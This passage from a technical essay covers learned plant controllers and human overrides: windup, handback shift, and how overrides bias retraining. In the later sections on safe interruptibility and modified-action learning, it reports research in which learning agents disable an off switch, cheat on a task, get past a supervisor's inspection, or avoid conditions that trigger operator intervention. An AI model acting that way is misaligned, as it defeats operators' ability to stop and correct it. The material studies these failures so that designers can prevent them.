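Here $\tau_D$ is the *average dwell time* and $N_0$, the chatter bound, allows an occasional burst of switches. If $N_0$ is 4 and $\tau_D$ is 30 minutes, four quick switches are acceptable, but no more than 52 are allowed over a whole day. To guarantee stability, the average dwell time may need to be longer than a fixed minimum would. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a dwell time guarantees stability as a fixed minimum but not as an average.

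The shortest safe time between switches is hard to find in general. *Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching* (2014) explains that researchers therefore look for upper bounds that a computer can check. Waiting that long is safe but may keep a controller in charge for longer than necessary. *Graph-Based Minimum Dwell Time and Average Dwell Time Computations* (2014) covers plants in which only certain switches are possible. Its approach would suit a plant where the learned controller hands over only to written rules, never directly to a person.

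Real plants complicate this in two ways. First, the person may not be a stable controller. If someone fixes a valve in one position while the process drifts, the error grows and the theorems above do not apply. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) extends the theory to such cases and includes an example that remains stable even though it spends more time under unstable than stable control. Second, plants and neural networks are nonlinear, and Hespanha and Morse warn that a forced dwell time can be dangerous in nonlinear systems. If the wrong controller is in charge, the state may run away before the dwell time ends, so a dwell time is a poor condition to place on an emergency stop.

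Hespanha and Morse analyse an alternative to a fixed wait for automatic supervisors. The supervisor keeps a running error score for every controller and switches only when another controller's score is lower by a set margin. With a margin of 20%, it would leave a controller scoring 12 in charge until another scored 10 or less. In the linear setting they study, a suitable margin keeps switching slow on average, even with noisy measurements. An operator who takes over at 46°F and hands back at 45.9°F has almost no margin, so small temperature fluctuations could cause a long series of switches.

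One takeover and one handback cannot make a plant unstable in this sense, because the errors die away once the switching ends. They can still cause a large temporary error, up to 4.5 times the original size in the example. Switching at any frequency is harmless if the same measure of error falls at every step under both controllers. That condition is easier to meet when the learned controller and its fallback only choose setpoints and the same PID loops always move the valves. Luo's trials changed controllers once a day, which is far too slow to be much of a test of whether switching causes instability.

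### Out-of-date memory

A controller may carry information from one step to the next, and an intervention can make that information wrong. The oldest example is the integral in a PID controller. It is the sum of past errors, and it works as intended only if the controller's commands reach the equipment.

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) illustrates the problem with a car on cruise control. The car meets a 6° slope and slows from its set speed of 20 metres per second. The controller opens the throttle fully, but the engine then produces only slightly more torque than it needs to overcome gravity, so the speed recovers slowly. The car is below its set speed for about twenty seconds, and the controller's integral of the speed error keeps growing although the throttle cannot open any further, a condition called *integrator windup*. When the car has regained its speed, the controller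 still commands more than full throttle, so the car overshoots and takes about fifteen more seconds to settle. An operator can cause windup in a plant by placing a tight limit on a valve, because the integral keeps growing while the valve is at the limit.

Manual control can also make the integral build up too far. Suppose the cooling coil's air should be at 55°F, and the invented settings are the same as before, so two degrees of excess heat add 10 points of valve opening at once and one more point at every step. The air is on target with the valve 40% open, so the integral accounts for all 40 points. An operator switches the loop to manual and closes the valve to 30%, and the air rises to 57°F and stays there for 40 steps. If the controller keeps adding up errors during this time, its integral climbs to 80. When the operator switches back to automatic, the controller adds 10 points for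 the two-degree error, and the valve jumps from 30% to 90%. The air then becomes much too cold, and it has to stay below 55°F until the errors in that direction cancel the 40 surplus points.

Control engineers have a standard remedy. While the operator has the valve, the controller adjusts its integral so that its own output follows the operator's setting. In Åström and Murray's version, the integral $z$ changes according to

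$$\frac{dz}{dt}=k_i\,(r-y)+k_{aw}\,(u-u_a)$$

where $r-y$ is the error, $u_a$ is the command the controller has calculated and $u$ is the one the equipment actually receives. If the two differ, the second term pulls $z$ until they nearly agree. In the example, the integral would settle close to 20, because 20 plus the immediate 10 points matches the operator's 30. Back in automatic, the valve would start from about 30% and open gradually. Engineers call this *bumpless transfer*, a change of control without a jump in output.

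Commercial equipment includes this function. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*, a manual page for an industrial controller, describes software that calculates backwards from the operator's setting to find the integral that would have produced it. However, *Implementation*, a textbook chapter on building PID controllers, describes two arrangements in which the output still jumps if the part of the command that depends on the current error and its trend isn't zero at the moment of switching.

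An operator can also make the valve jump by changing the gain, without taking manual control. If the controller stores a plain sum of errors and multiplies it by the gain afterwards, as in the PID formula at the beginning, a new gain rescales the contribution of all past errors. Suppose the air is on target, the valve is at 40%, and someone doubles $K_p$. The integral's contribution doubles, and the valve moves to 80% although nothing was wrong. The method in the *Implementation* chapter avoids this by multiplying each error by the current gain before adding it to the sum, so a new gain applies only to later errors.

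Smooth transfer only prevents a sudden valve movement when the controller takes over from a person. The controller still starts from wherever the person left the valve. If that setting was poor, correcting it takes time, and on a plant close to a limit, a quick jump to the right setting might have been better.

Many advanced controllers store more than a sum of errors. Some contain an *observer*, a model that uses the commands sent to the plant and the sensor readings to estimate quantities that no sensor measures. Åström and Murray point out that the estimate goes wrong if the observer receives the controller's intended command when the equipment did something else. They solve this by giving the observer the command that took effect, and they do the same for manual control.

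The same reasoning should apply to learned controllers that use *recurrent* neural networks, which keep a numerical summary of what has happened so far. If the network is paused during an override, this summary describes the plant as it was before the operator stepped in. If the network keeps running but receives its own proposed actions instead of the operator's, the summary includes actions that were never taken. Giving the network the real readings and the operator's actions during the override avoids both errors.

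When an operator hands control back to a PID controller, an engineer can solve for the one number that makes the controller's output match the operator's setting. A network's memory may contain hundreds of numbers with no individual meaning, and many combinations could produce the same output now but different outputs a minute later, so matching the operator's setting does not guarantee a smooth return. A designer can still limit how fast the command may change after the switch.

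This problem cannot affect a controller without memory. The controller in Luo's trials scored possible actions from the current readings, so it stored little that could go out of date. The PID loops below such a controller do have memory, and a person who takes over a valve interrupts those loops as well as the learned controller.

### States the controller rarely saw in training

An override changes the plant's state as well as who controls it. A person may run machines in a combination that the learned controller never chooses, or let a tank fill to a level it would have avoided. When the controller resumes, it operates under distribution shift caused by the intervention.

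In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) measured the effect on four kinds of simulated walking robot. They trained 160 controllers, ten for each combination of robot and training method. They let one controller run a robot, then handed control to another partway through a successful, high-reward run. They counted the second controller as failing if the robot fell. The robots almost never fell when the original controllers continued from the same positions, so the positions were recoverable.

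A controller trained with PPO, a common method, to run a two-legged humanoid robot failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests, but in 81.6% of tests where it took over from another PPO controller. The two controllers differed only in the random numbers used in training. With soft actor-critic (SAC), the most reliable of the methods, the failure rate after a takeover was 38.0%.

The recordings suggested that the failures occurred because each controller kept the humanoid balanced by holding its upper body in a particular posture, and this posture differed between controllers. A controller that took over had to move the body into its own posture without falling, which it had seldom practised. Most failures came soon after the takeover. When a SAC controller got through this period, it usually performed almost as well as the one it had replaced.

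Errors compound because the controller's actions determine which states it meets next. A poor action in an unfamiliar state can lead to a stranger state, where the next action is likely to be worse. As an illustration, let $d$ measure how far the plant is from familiar conditions, and suppose that

$$d_{t+1}=0.7\,d_t+0.2\,d_t^2$$

The first term represents the controller removing 30% of the deviation at each step. The second is the error it adds, which grows faster than the deviation itself. A deviation of 1 falls to 0.9, 0.79 and then 0.68, while a deviation of 2 rises to 2.2, 2.5 and then 3.0. The threshold between shrinking and growing is 1.5, so two interventions that look similar to an operator can have opposite results. Training that covers more states makes the added error smaller. If it reduces the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.05, the threshold rises to 6.

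Lan and colleagues tried two kinds of broader training. In the simpler one, a new SAC controller began many of its practice runs from states that other trained controllers had reached. This helped only when the states came from several controllers. With states from just one, the humanoid's failure rate rose from 38.0% to 55.7%, possibly because the new controller fitted too closely to that one example. With eight, the rate fell to 11.4%, and with sixteen it was 13.2%, so the benefit had levelled off.

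Training all those extra controllers takes a long time, so the second method used only the controller's own training history. It saved good states from earlier in training, when the controller behaved differently, and restarted practice runs from them. For each restart, it picked five saved states and used the one with the lowest predicted reward, assuming the controller now handled that one worst. The table gives the results when one SAC controller took over from another.

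| Robot | Failures, ordinary SAC training | Failures, training restarted from old states |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 5.8% |
| Two-legged walker | 26.9% | 7.3% |
| One-legged hopper | 32.6% | 9.8% |

The improvement did not reduce the controllers' performance in ordinary runs. Choosing difficult states mattered a good deal, since restarting the humanoid from randomly chosen old states left the rate at 19.7%. Even the best version failed in 25.2% of takeovers from the group of humanoid controllers that had caused ordinary SAC the most trouble. Those controllers came from a method that makes a robot tolerate small errors in its sensor readings, but they failed in 77.0% of takeovers from one another.

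These percentages do not apply directly to industrial plants, because the robots fall within moments if the controller makes a mistake, and plant operators usually have longer to respond. The fourth robot, which has four legs and is hard to tip over, is probably a better comparison for a slow process such as a chilled-water loop. Its SAC controllers failed in fewer than 3% of takeovers. A process that people find hard to hold steady, like the butadiene column at Yokkaichi, may be closer to the two-legged robots, though nobody has published a test of this kind on such a process.

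How unfamiliar the state is also depends on who had control. If a controller was trained on records of conventional control, its data includes many states that the conventional rules produce, so taking over from those rules may cause little trouble. Taking over from an operator who has been improvising is riskier. Luo's controller took over from the rules every other day and retrained daily on its own data, so it probably adapted to the states they left, but it had no similar training with manual operation.

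The plant can also appear to behave differently when a person leaves. *Shared Linear Quadratic Regulation Control* (Abu-Khalaf, Karaman and Rus, 2019) treats helping a human who remains in control and taking over after the human has left as two problems that need separate solutions. Suppose that an error grows by 20% per step if nobody acts, and that the operator's corrections remove 50% of the error present at the start of each step, while the controller's remove 10%. Together they leave 60% of the error after each step. If the operator leaves and the controller carries on as before, the error grows by 10% per step. A controller that has only learned to assist may therefore fail when it is alone, even from an ordinary state.

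The controller's own predictions can give some warning of a bad handback. In Lan's humanoid tests, SAC controllers predicted an average future reward of 590 in states familiar to them. When they took over in states left by other SAC controllers, the average prediction was 305 in the cases where they went on to succeed and 103 in the cases where they fell. For the one-legged robot, the corresponding figures were 363, 355 and 337, which are too close together to be much use. Before relying on such a signal, a plant's engineers would need to check whether it separates good handbacks from bad ones on their own equipment.

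Where a good simulator exists, developers can prepare a controller for interventions by interrupting it at random during training, running the plant for a while on recorded or simulated operator actions, and then making the controller resume. The single-controller result suggests that these actions should reflect many operators' habits, because practice with one person's style could make the controller worse at taking over from anyone else.

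## What repeated overrides do to a controller that keeps learning

An override can go on affecting a plant long after it ends if the controller retrains on what happened. This could have happened with Luo and colleagues' controller, which retrained every day on data from the plant, but not with a controller that engineers train in a simulator and then leave unchanged. The evidence on this effect comes from theory and small simulations.

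### Errors in the training data

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller can set a chiller to 6°C or 7°C. The plant uses 100 kWh an hour at 6°C and 96 at 7°C, so 7°C is better. Operators change a quarter of the 6°C commands to 9°C, which uses only 80 kWh but would make the building too warm if it went on for long. If the log stores the command instead of the temperature the chiller actually ran at, the estimate for 6°C becomes

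$$0.75\times 100+0.25\times 80=95$$

After retraining, the controller selects 6°C and wastes 4 kWh in each hour that operators don't override it. Logging the executed action corrects this error, because the 80 kWh is then attributed to 9°C.

The figure of 95 is still a correct forecast of what follows a 6°C command as long as operators keep changing a quarter of those commands, and is wrong only as an estimate of what 6°C water costs. Which figure the controller should learn from depends on whether the overrides will continue.

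An accurate log of actions can also mislead a controller that learns from results over a period of time. Luo and colleagues trained their networks on the plant's average power use, typically over the 15 minutes after each action. If the chiller in the example runs at 6°C for ten minutes and an operator then switches it to 9°C, the average rate over the 15 minutes is 93.3, and the training data records that figure as the result of the 6°C command.

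For limits on sensor readings, the networks learned to predict the highest (or lowest) value reached during the period. Suppose an action would have let the water warm to 47°F, past a limit of 45°F, but an operator stepped in at 44°F. The highest recorded reading is then 44°F, and the controller learns that the action was safe. Luo and colleagues do not report this happening, but it could happen to any controller trained this way. The training data will contain less evidence of danger the better operators are at preventing violations.

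Deleting every record that contains an override does not solve the problem, because it is also likely to introduce a bias, as Orseau and Armstrong (2016) warn in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. For example, the 100 kWh at 6°C might be an average of 90 in mild hours and 130 in hot ones, with a quarter of the hours hot. If operators override the controller in every hot hour, the average in the remaining records will be 90 kWh. A controller that also records the weather would avoid this false average, but it would have no data on 6°C in hot weather.

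### Missing experience

A controller that overestimates how well an action will work corrects its estimate when it tries the action and gets a worse result than it predicted. If an operator blocks the action every time, the controller never gets that result and may keep proposing the same bad action for months. The operator may then reasonably conclude that the controller never learns.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an extreme case in which the learner never chooses the actions it learns from. They trained pairs of neural networks on Atari video games. One network played while the other was passive, and both learned from the same examples of that play in the same order. The networks differed only in their random starting values, but the passive one generally did much worse. Across 57 games, the two disagreed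 on the best action in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 games, the passive network badly overestimated the value of some actions, and the errors grew as training went on.

In a second version, the researchers copied a network that already played well and trained the copy only on data from the original's continued play. The copy soon got worse in all but the easiest games. Storing more data slowed the decline but usually did not prevent it. Having the original take more random actions helped considerably, because the data then included the results of actions that a good player would rarely choose.

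The passive networks never acted during training, whereas a controller that operators override for a few hours a week still gathers plenty of its own experience. The result is more relevant to plants where people run the process for long periods while the controller keeps retraining on their data, and to situations in which operators always take over, such as very hot afternoons.

### A model of overridden learning

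Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, provide a general way to analyse the problem. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, combines the states, actions, rewards and discount $\gamma$ described earlier with the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It assumes that the plant carries out whatever action the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt add a rule

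$$P_A(a\mid \pi,s)$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ is the one executed in state $s$ when the controller's policy is $\pi$. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. In the chiller example, if the policy always commands 6°C, the rule assigns 75% to 6°C and 25% to 9°C. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who examines how the controller would behave elsewhere before letting it act. Worn equipment that does not do what it is told fits the same model.

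The common ways of training a controller all aim at the same best policy when there are no overrides, but overrides can make them aim at different ones. The most direct method tries out complete policies and keeps those that earn the most reward. It adapts to overrides because it compares policies only by their final score. In the example, it would choose 6°C, since commanding 6°C uses 95 kWh on average while the overrides last.

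Other methods learn the action value $Q(s,a)$ from

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for the executed action, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the next action. They differ in which next action they put into the formula.

*Q-learning* uses the action with the highest value in the next state, whatever the plant does there, so its formula does not depend on the modification rule. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody modified its actions. In the example, it chooses 7°C.

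*Sarsa*, another standard method, normally updates its value estimates using the next action the controller takes. When overrides occur, that could mean either the action the policy chose or the one the plant executed. If the update uses the policy's choice, Sarsa ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. If it uses the executed action, the controller accounts for overrides at later steps but not for an override of the action it is currently choosing. There may also be no stable solution in this second case. Langlois and Everitt construct a small example in which every candidate policy leads the controller to switch to a different one.

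*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple test problems from 2017, attributed the difference to whether a method learns about the policy it is following. That explanation is incomplete, because both forms of Sarsa learn about the policy they are following but only one reacts to overrides.

### Tests in small simulated worlds

Langlois and Everitt ran the four methods on two problems from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which a simulated agent walks across a grid to a goal. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on the way unless it first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which 90% of its moves are random. The table shows what each method learned.

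| Learning method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the policy's next action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the executed next action | Yes | No |
| Direct reward maximisation | Yes | No |

No method handled both the supervisor's modifications and the whisky correctly. A method that ignores the modifications also ignores the whisky's effects. The industrial equivalent of the whisky would be an operating mode that wears out a valve until it no longer follows commands. A controller that treats the valve's wrong positions as overrides would not learn from them to avoid that mode.

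The designers can get both right by treating the two kinds of modification differently. If the log stores the action before the whisky changed it, the random moves become part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid drinking. This works if the modification depends only on the current state and the policy's choice in that state, and not otherwise.

A third test gave the agent a choice between a real task and a simulated one. Honest work earned 2 in the real task and 0 in the simulated one, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 3 in the real task and 1 in the simulated one. A supervisor inspected the policy and aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3, if the inspection found cheating. One time in ten, the agent was sent to the task it hadn't chosen.

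Q-learning chose the real task, tried to cheat and was stopped every time. Calculated from the rewards, this behaviour averages −2.6, compared with 1.8 for doing the task without cheating. Q-learning had started out not cheating because of how the software broke ties, so its results became much worse as it learned. Sarsa with the executed next action moved to the simulated task and cheated there, for an average of 0.6. Direct reward maximisation got the highest reward by getting past the supervisor's check. Langlois and Everitt also cite earlier work in which a learner defeated a filter on its actions.

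Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's behaviour may be preferable despite the low reward, because it makes the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. In a plant, a controller that keeps proposing actions operators reject is a nuisance, but it shows engineers that the reward or the limits need attention.

These tests cover only some of the learning methods that plants might use. In a further experiment, a simple policy-gradient method, from the same family as PPO, behaved differently from all four, and Langlois and Everitt left its analysis to future work.

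### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong had studied a narrower case, in which a supervisor temporarily replaces the controller's policy with another one. In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, and it gets a higher reward for carrying. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. These interruptions lower the average reward for working outside, so the robot may learn to stay inside even though the outdoor work is more important.

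A learner is *safely interruptible* if, after enough training, it chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning has this property. Ordinary Sarsa does not, but it gains the property if its update uses an action drawn from the controller's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

A small example from their proof shows how a learner without the property can lose reward. One option gives a reward of 0.9 at every step. The other gives 1 at every step but passes through a state where an interruption reduces the reward to 0. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the total discounted rewards are 1.8 and 2, so the second option is better. If interruptions occur at least half the time in that state, the second option's total falls below 1.75, and a learner that adapts switches permanently to the first. It is never interrupted after that, so its later records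 contain no sign of the problem.

Something similar could happen in a plant even if the controller cannot disable a switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents build override mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, and a switch in the DCS generally does this. The controller can still reduce overrides by keeping the plant away from conditions in which operators tend to step in. This is useful learning if those conditions are dangerous, but if they are efficient and only look odd, as the settings in Iowa did, the plant slowly loses savings. Operators might take the drop in interventions as a sign of improvement.

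### When ignoring overrides is a mistake

A controller that ignores overrides has no incentive to avoid supervision, but it plans as though it will stay in control. This works badly when the overrides are permanent. In the chilled-water tank example described earlier, suppose that operators now switch every morning to the conventional rules, which ignore the tank. A Q-learning controller that learned its values before this practice began would keep filling the tank each night. As with the stop at dawn, the plant would use more energy than if it had run under conventional control throughout.

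If the log stored the controller's proposed action each morning together with the energy the plant then used, the operators' routine would become part of the environment. The controller would learn that stored water saves nothing and would stop filling the tank. Storing the proposed action instead of the executed one is therefore the right choice here, although it caused the error in the 6°C example.

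Permanent automatic checks should also be treated as part of the environment, as Luo and colleagues did with the building management system's changes to commands. Planned interruptions are harder to handle. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a system that people stop every night at 2 a.m. The system should prepare for the stop without resisting it, and they suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

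Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of recording actions that an automatic safety check had replaced. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a study of drone control, describes such replacement as common. Krasowski and colleagues used five learning algorithms, each with ten random starting points, to stabilise a simulated drone. They got the best results and the fewest replacements by storing the proposed action and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the check replaced it. Storing the executed action lowered performance, possibly because some of the algorithms are meant to learn only from actions that their own policy chose.

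The penalty can be understood from the 6°C example. If each overridden command counts as using $p$ extra kWh, the estimate for 6°C becomes

$$0.75\times100+0.25\times(80+p)=95+0.25p$$

Any penalty above 4 makes 7°C look better again, and a penalty of 20 restores the estimate for 6°C to its true figure of 100 kWh. However, if 7°C used 102 kWh, 6°C would be the better setting, and a penalty of 40 would raise its estimate to 105 kWh and make the controller abandon it. Krasowski's check replaced only actions that it could not verify as safe, and it stayed in place throughout. Operators also override actions that are merely unfamiliar, and a penalty would train the controller to avoid those too.

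### Conditions that plants may not meet

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply only if the controller tries every action in every state infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt point out that ordinary random exploration does not guarantee this, since the supervisor may block the exploratory actions. The proofs also cover only methods that keep a separate value for each state-action pair. Luo's controller had far more possible actions than samples to learn from, so it had to estimate nearly all values by generalising with a neural network.

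Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, which is not true of a plant after serious damage. And a plant changes while the controller converges. Luo and colleagues describe heat exchangers that gradually foul and recover their efficiency at once when someone cleans them.

The requirement for exploration conflicts most sharply with industrial practice over the stop button. If operators interrupt every time in some situation, the controller never finds out what its own actions would have done there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the interruption fail occasionally during learning, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. One of their schedules sets the chance of a successful interruption at step $t$ to

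$$\theta_t=1-\frac{c'}{\log t}$$

where $c'$ is a constant of at most 1. With $c'$ at 1, the controller would ignore about 14% of stop requests after 1,000 steps and still ignore 7% after a million, which is more than nine years at one step every five minutes. A smaller constant reduces these figures but also slows learning. No plant could accept a stop button that works this way. With a reliable button, the guarantee lapses wherever operators always step in, although it can survive where they do so only some of the time.

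*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that when several agents are learning at once, interrupting them may also change the joint policy they end up with. This would matter at a site like Fadhili, where several controllers work on one unit, if those controllers kept learning during operation.

Engineers may have good reasons not to use Q-learning. Luo and colleagues trained on the results of the recorded behaviour, partly because learning about one policy from another policy's stored data is known to be unreliable. Q-learning may therefore perform badly on the limited data a plant can supply, even though it ignores overrides in theory.

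### Choosing what to train on

Luo's team eventually discarded the records from the hand-written rules, for a reason that also applies to data from operators who always respond to a situation the same way.

Suppose that a plant's power use in kilowatts is half the cooling load in tons plus twice the pump speed in per cent, and that the rules always set the pump speed to a tenth of the load. At 300 tons, the pump runs at 30% and the plant uses 210 kW. At 500 tons, it runs at 50% and the plant uses 350 kW. In every record, power is exactly 0.7 times the load. A network that ignores pump speed can fit these records perfectly, but it will predict that slowing the pump saves no power. A single record of 300 tons with the pump at 20%, where the plant uses 190 kW, would contradict that prediction.

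The real networks made a similar error. Luo and colleagues removed many of the inputs so the networks had to rely more on the actions. This helped, but the networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, although those pumps draw a lot of power. The team suspected, but could not test, that the fixed behaviour of the rules made it impossible to separate the pumps' effect from the effects of everything else that changed with them.

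Overrides can make the data more informative when operators try different settings under similar conditions, since the Atari experiments suggest that such variety is valuable. They can make the data less informative when operators follow a fixed pattern like the one in the rules, such as always choosing 9°C on hot afternoons. Those operators may also be responding to something that no sensor records.

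If engineers log the controller's proposed action, the executed action and who chose the executed action, they can treat a permanent safety check as part of the plant and a temporary override as an outside event. They can also change that decision later if a temporary practice becomes routine. They need both actions in the log to do this.

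## Experiments in which people correct a learning controller

Whether a controller should learn from an override depends partly on how good the override was. Researchers have measured this mainly on robot arms, where mistakes do little damage and each attempt is short. The experiment closest to process control uses a simulated greenhouse and a simulated grower.

### Simulated growers in a greenhouse

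Xiao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Grower-in-the-loop interactive reinforcement learning for greenhouse climate control*, trained a controller to grow lettuce in winter. Every hour it could raise, lower or keep the temperature setpoint, the carbon dioxide setpoint and the ventilation rate, and feedback loops tracked the two setpoints. The reward was the value of new growth minus the cost of heat and carbon dioxide, with a penalty whenever the indoor climate went outside its limits. The controller learned with PPO, which Lan, Zhang and Hsieh also used for some of their walking robots.

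A program simulated the grower, basing its advice on the climate in which the crop would grow fastest at that moment, whatever the heating cost. This advice was a poor guide to profit. A controller trained only on the simulated grower's advice earned 0.71 guilders per square metre over a growing cycle (the model uses old Dutch prices), while one trained on profit without any grower earned 1.91.

The researchers combined the grower's input with the profit reward in three ways. In *policy shaping*, the grower assigns a probability to each action, and the software multiplies it by the controller's probability for that action. Suppose the controller would raise the temperature with probability 0.2, hold it with 0.3 and lower it with 0.5, and the grower assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The products are 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 46%, 35% and 19%, so raising the temperature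 is now the most likely choice.

In *control sharing*, the grower only rates actions as good (+1) or bad (−1). A network learns to predict these ratings, and the software sometimes replaces the controller's action with the one that has the highest predicted rating. This is an override in the strict sense. *Reward shaping* uses the same ratings but leaves the choice of action to the controller and changes its reward to

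$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta F(s,a)$$

where $F$ is the predicted rating and $\beta$ its weight. In the other two methods, $\beta$ is the probability that the grower's input affects the action at a given step. It fell steadily to zero over the first 400,000 of 500,000 training steps, so the controllers ran without any grower in the final tests. The table shows what they earned on average in seven 56-day growing cycles, for different starting values of $\beta$. The controller trained without a grower earned 1.91.

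| Starting β | Policy shaping | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 2.01 | 1.68 |
| 0.2 | 2.07 | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.89 | 1.72 |

With each method at its best weight, policy shaping raised profit by 8.4% and control sharing raised it by 6.8%, while reward shaping lowered it by 9.4%. These figures somewhat overstate the methods' performance, because the researchers chose the best weights using the test results. Averaged over all four weights, policy shaping raised profit by 4.7% and control sharing by 3.5%, while reward shaping lowered it by 10.7%.

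Control sharing and reward shaping received the same kind of ratings, so the difference in their results probably comes from how they used them. Under control sharing, the controller tries actions the grower would like and then receives the actual profit, so it can learn when extra heating doesn't increase profit. Under reward shaping, the controller counts the grower's approval as money and can't distinguish the two. It harvested less lettuce. With the other two methods, the harvest stayed about the same while energy and carbon dioxide use fell by around 10%.

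The choice of weights may have made reward shaping perform worse than it could have. Earnings of 1.91 over 1,344 hours come to about 0.0014 an hour, while a good rating was worth 0.05 even at the smallest starting weight. If the software added the two without rescaling them, a good rating at that weight initially counted about 35 times as much as an average hour's profit.

Better advice did not always produce a better controller. When a trained controller that earned 2.21 acted as the grower, policy shaping gave results between 1.94 and 2.01, below the 2.07 it reached with the flawed advice. Xiao and colleagues suspect a side effect of PPO, which reinforces an action when its result is better than the estimated average. Suppose the controller's own action earns 10 and the grower's earns 6. If the grower decides a fifth of the time, the average is 9.2, so PPO reinforces the controller's own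 action. They warn that other learning methods may not benefit in this way.

They also gave the software a rating or piece of advice for every training step in these comparisons. A real grower making one decision an hour would need about 46 years to make 400,000. With less feedback, the network predicted it much less accurately, although accuracy fell less for advice about which action to take than for good-or-bad ratings.

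### How often people's corrections help

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who were familiar with operating robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated arm on three object-handling tasks. They watched two camera views while the robot learned and could take over with a hand controller whenever it seemed to be failing or making no progress. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the robot in roughly 40,000 of them.

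To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a separate reference controller for each task, along with an estimate $Q^*(s,a)$ of how valuable each action was. The robot earned a reward only when it completed the task, and the discount $\gamma$ made a later success worth less. The value of an action therefore depends on how soon success follows:

$$Q^*(s,a)\propto\gamma^{\,n(s,a)}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of steps to the goal if the robot takes action $a$ and the reference controller controls it from then on. If $\gamma$ were 0.97, an action that left 20 steps would have a value of 0.54, and one that left 30 would have a value of 0.40. "Better" means the human action had a higher estimated value than the robot's, because it should lead to success sooner.

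By this measure, the human action was better in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. These percentages do not measure how much each correction helped or hurt. If 60% of corrections saved five steps each and the other 40% added ten, the corrections would slow the robot down overall even though most of them helped.

On average, reaching the goal took 3.16 times as many steps after an action taken during an intervention as after the best available action. When people demonstrated the whole task, the ratio was 1.91. Someone who takes over midway may have to start from an awkward position, which could explain part of the gap. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was further from success at the end than at the beginning.

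However, the reference controller's scores favor its own way of doing a task. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often solved a task differently from the trained controllers, for example by grasping an object from the other side. The first move of a good alternative can score badly if the reference controller would not have continued that way. Its value estimates may also be unreliable in positions it rarely reached. The true share of helpful corrections could therefore be higher than reported.

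The study also found that the robot's estimated value had levelled off or fallen in the steps before people took over, although its latest action was about as good as at other times. In held-out data, a rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad actions. Both rules raised many false alarms, and only 17.5% of the moments flagged by the better rule were real interventions.

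A plant controller that is working correctly can also look stalled, as when it fills the chilled-water tank overnight.

### Learning from corrections of uneven quality

The simplest way to learn from corrections is to copy them, but this works badly if many of them are poor. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2024), by a robotics team unconnected with the chiller trials, instead trains a controller on the decision to intervene. The controller receives a negative reward for what led up to an intervention, whatever the person did next. In VentureBeat's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes, and the car should learn to avoid the situation that alarmed the driver rather than to brake hard.

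VentureBeat reports that in simulations this method did two to three times as well on average as the best versions of DAgger, a standard method that copies an expert's corrections, and five times as well when the corrections were poor. According to *RLIF*, a poor supervisor can still make the result worse in principle.

Those simulations assumed that a supervisor steps in when the robot's current action is bad, but Teegavarapu and colleagues did not see people do this. They had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn either task in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. The trial was short, and the team that ran it had a competing method. Luo and Dong's team also had some success with human supervisors on physical robots, including folding cloth. Still, the result suggests that a method tuned on simulated supervisors may work less well than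 expected with real ones.

The competing method, Q-OIL, does nearly the opposite by adding a bonus $b$ to the reward for steps in which a person is in control, to encourage the robot to explore in that direction. The robot could learn to get into trouble because a takeover earns the bonus. With a bonus of 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, ordinary learning would add 0.45 to the value of the action just before the takeover, which is probably part of what went wrong.

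Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping two value estimates. One, $Q_{\text{task}}$, ignores the bonus. The other, which guides the robot's choices, aims for

$$r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

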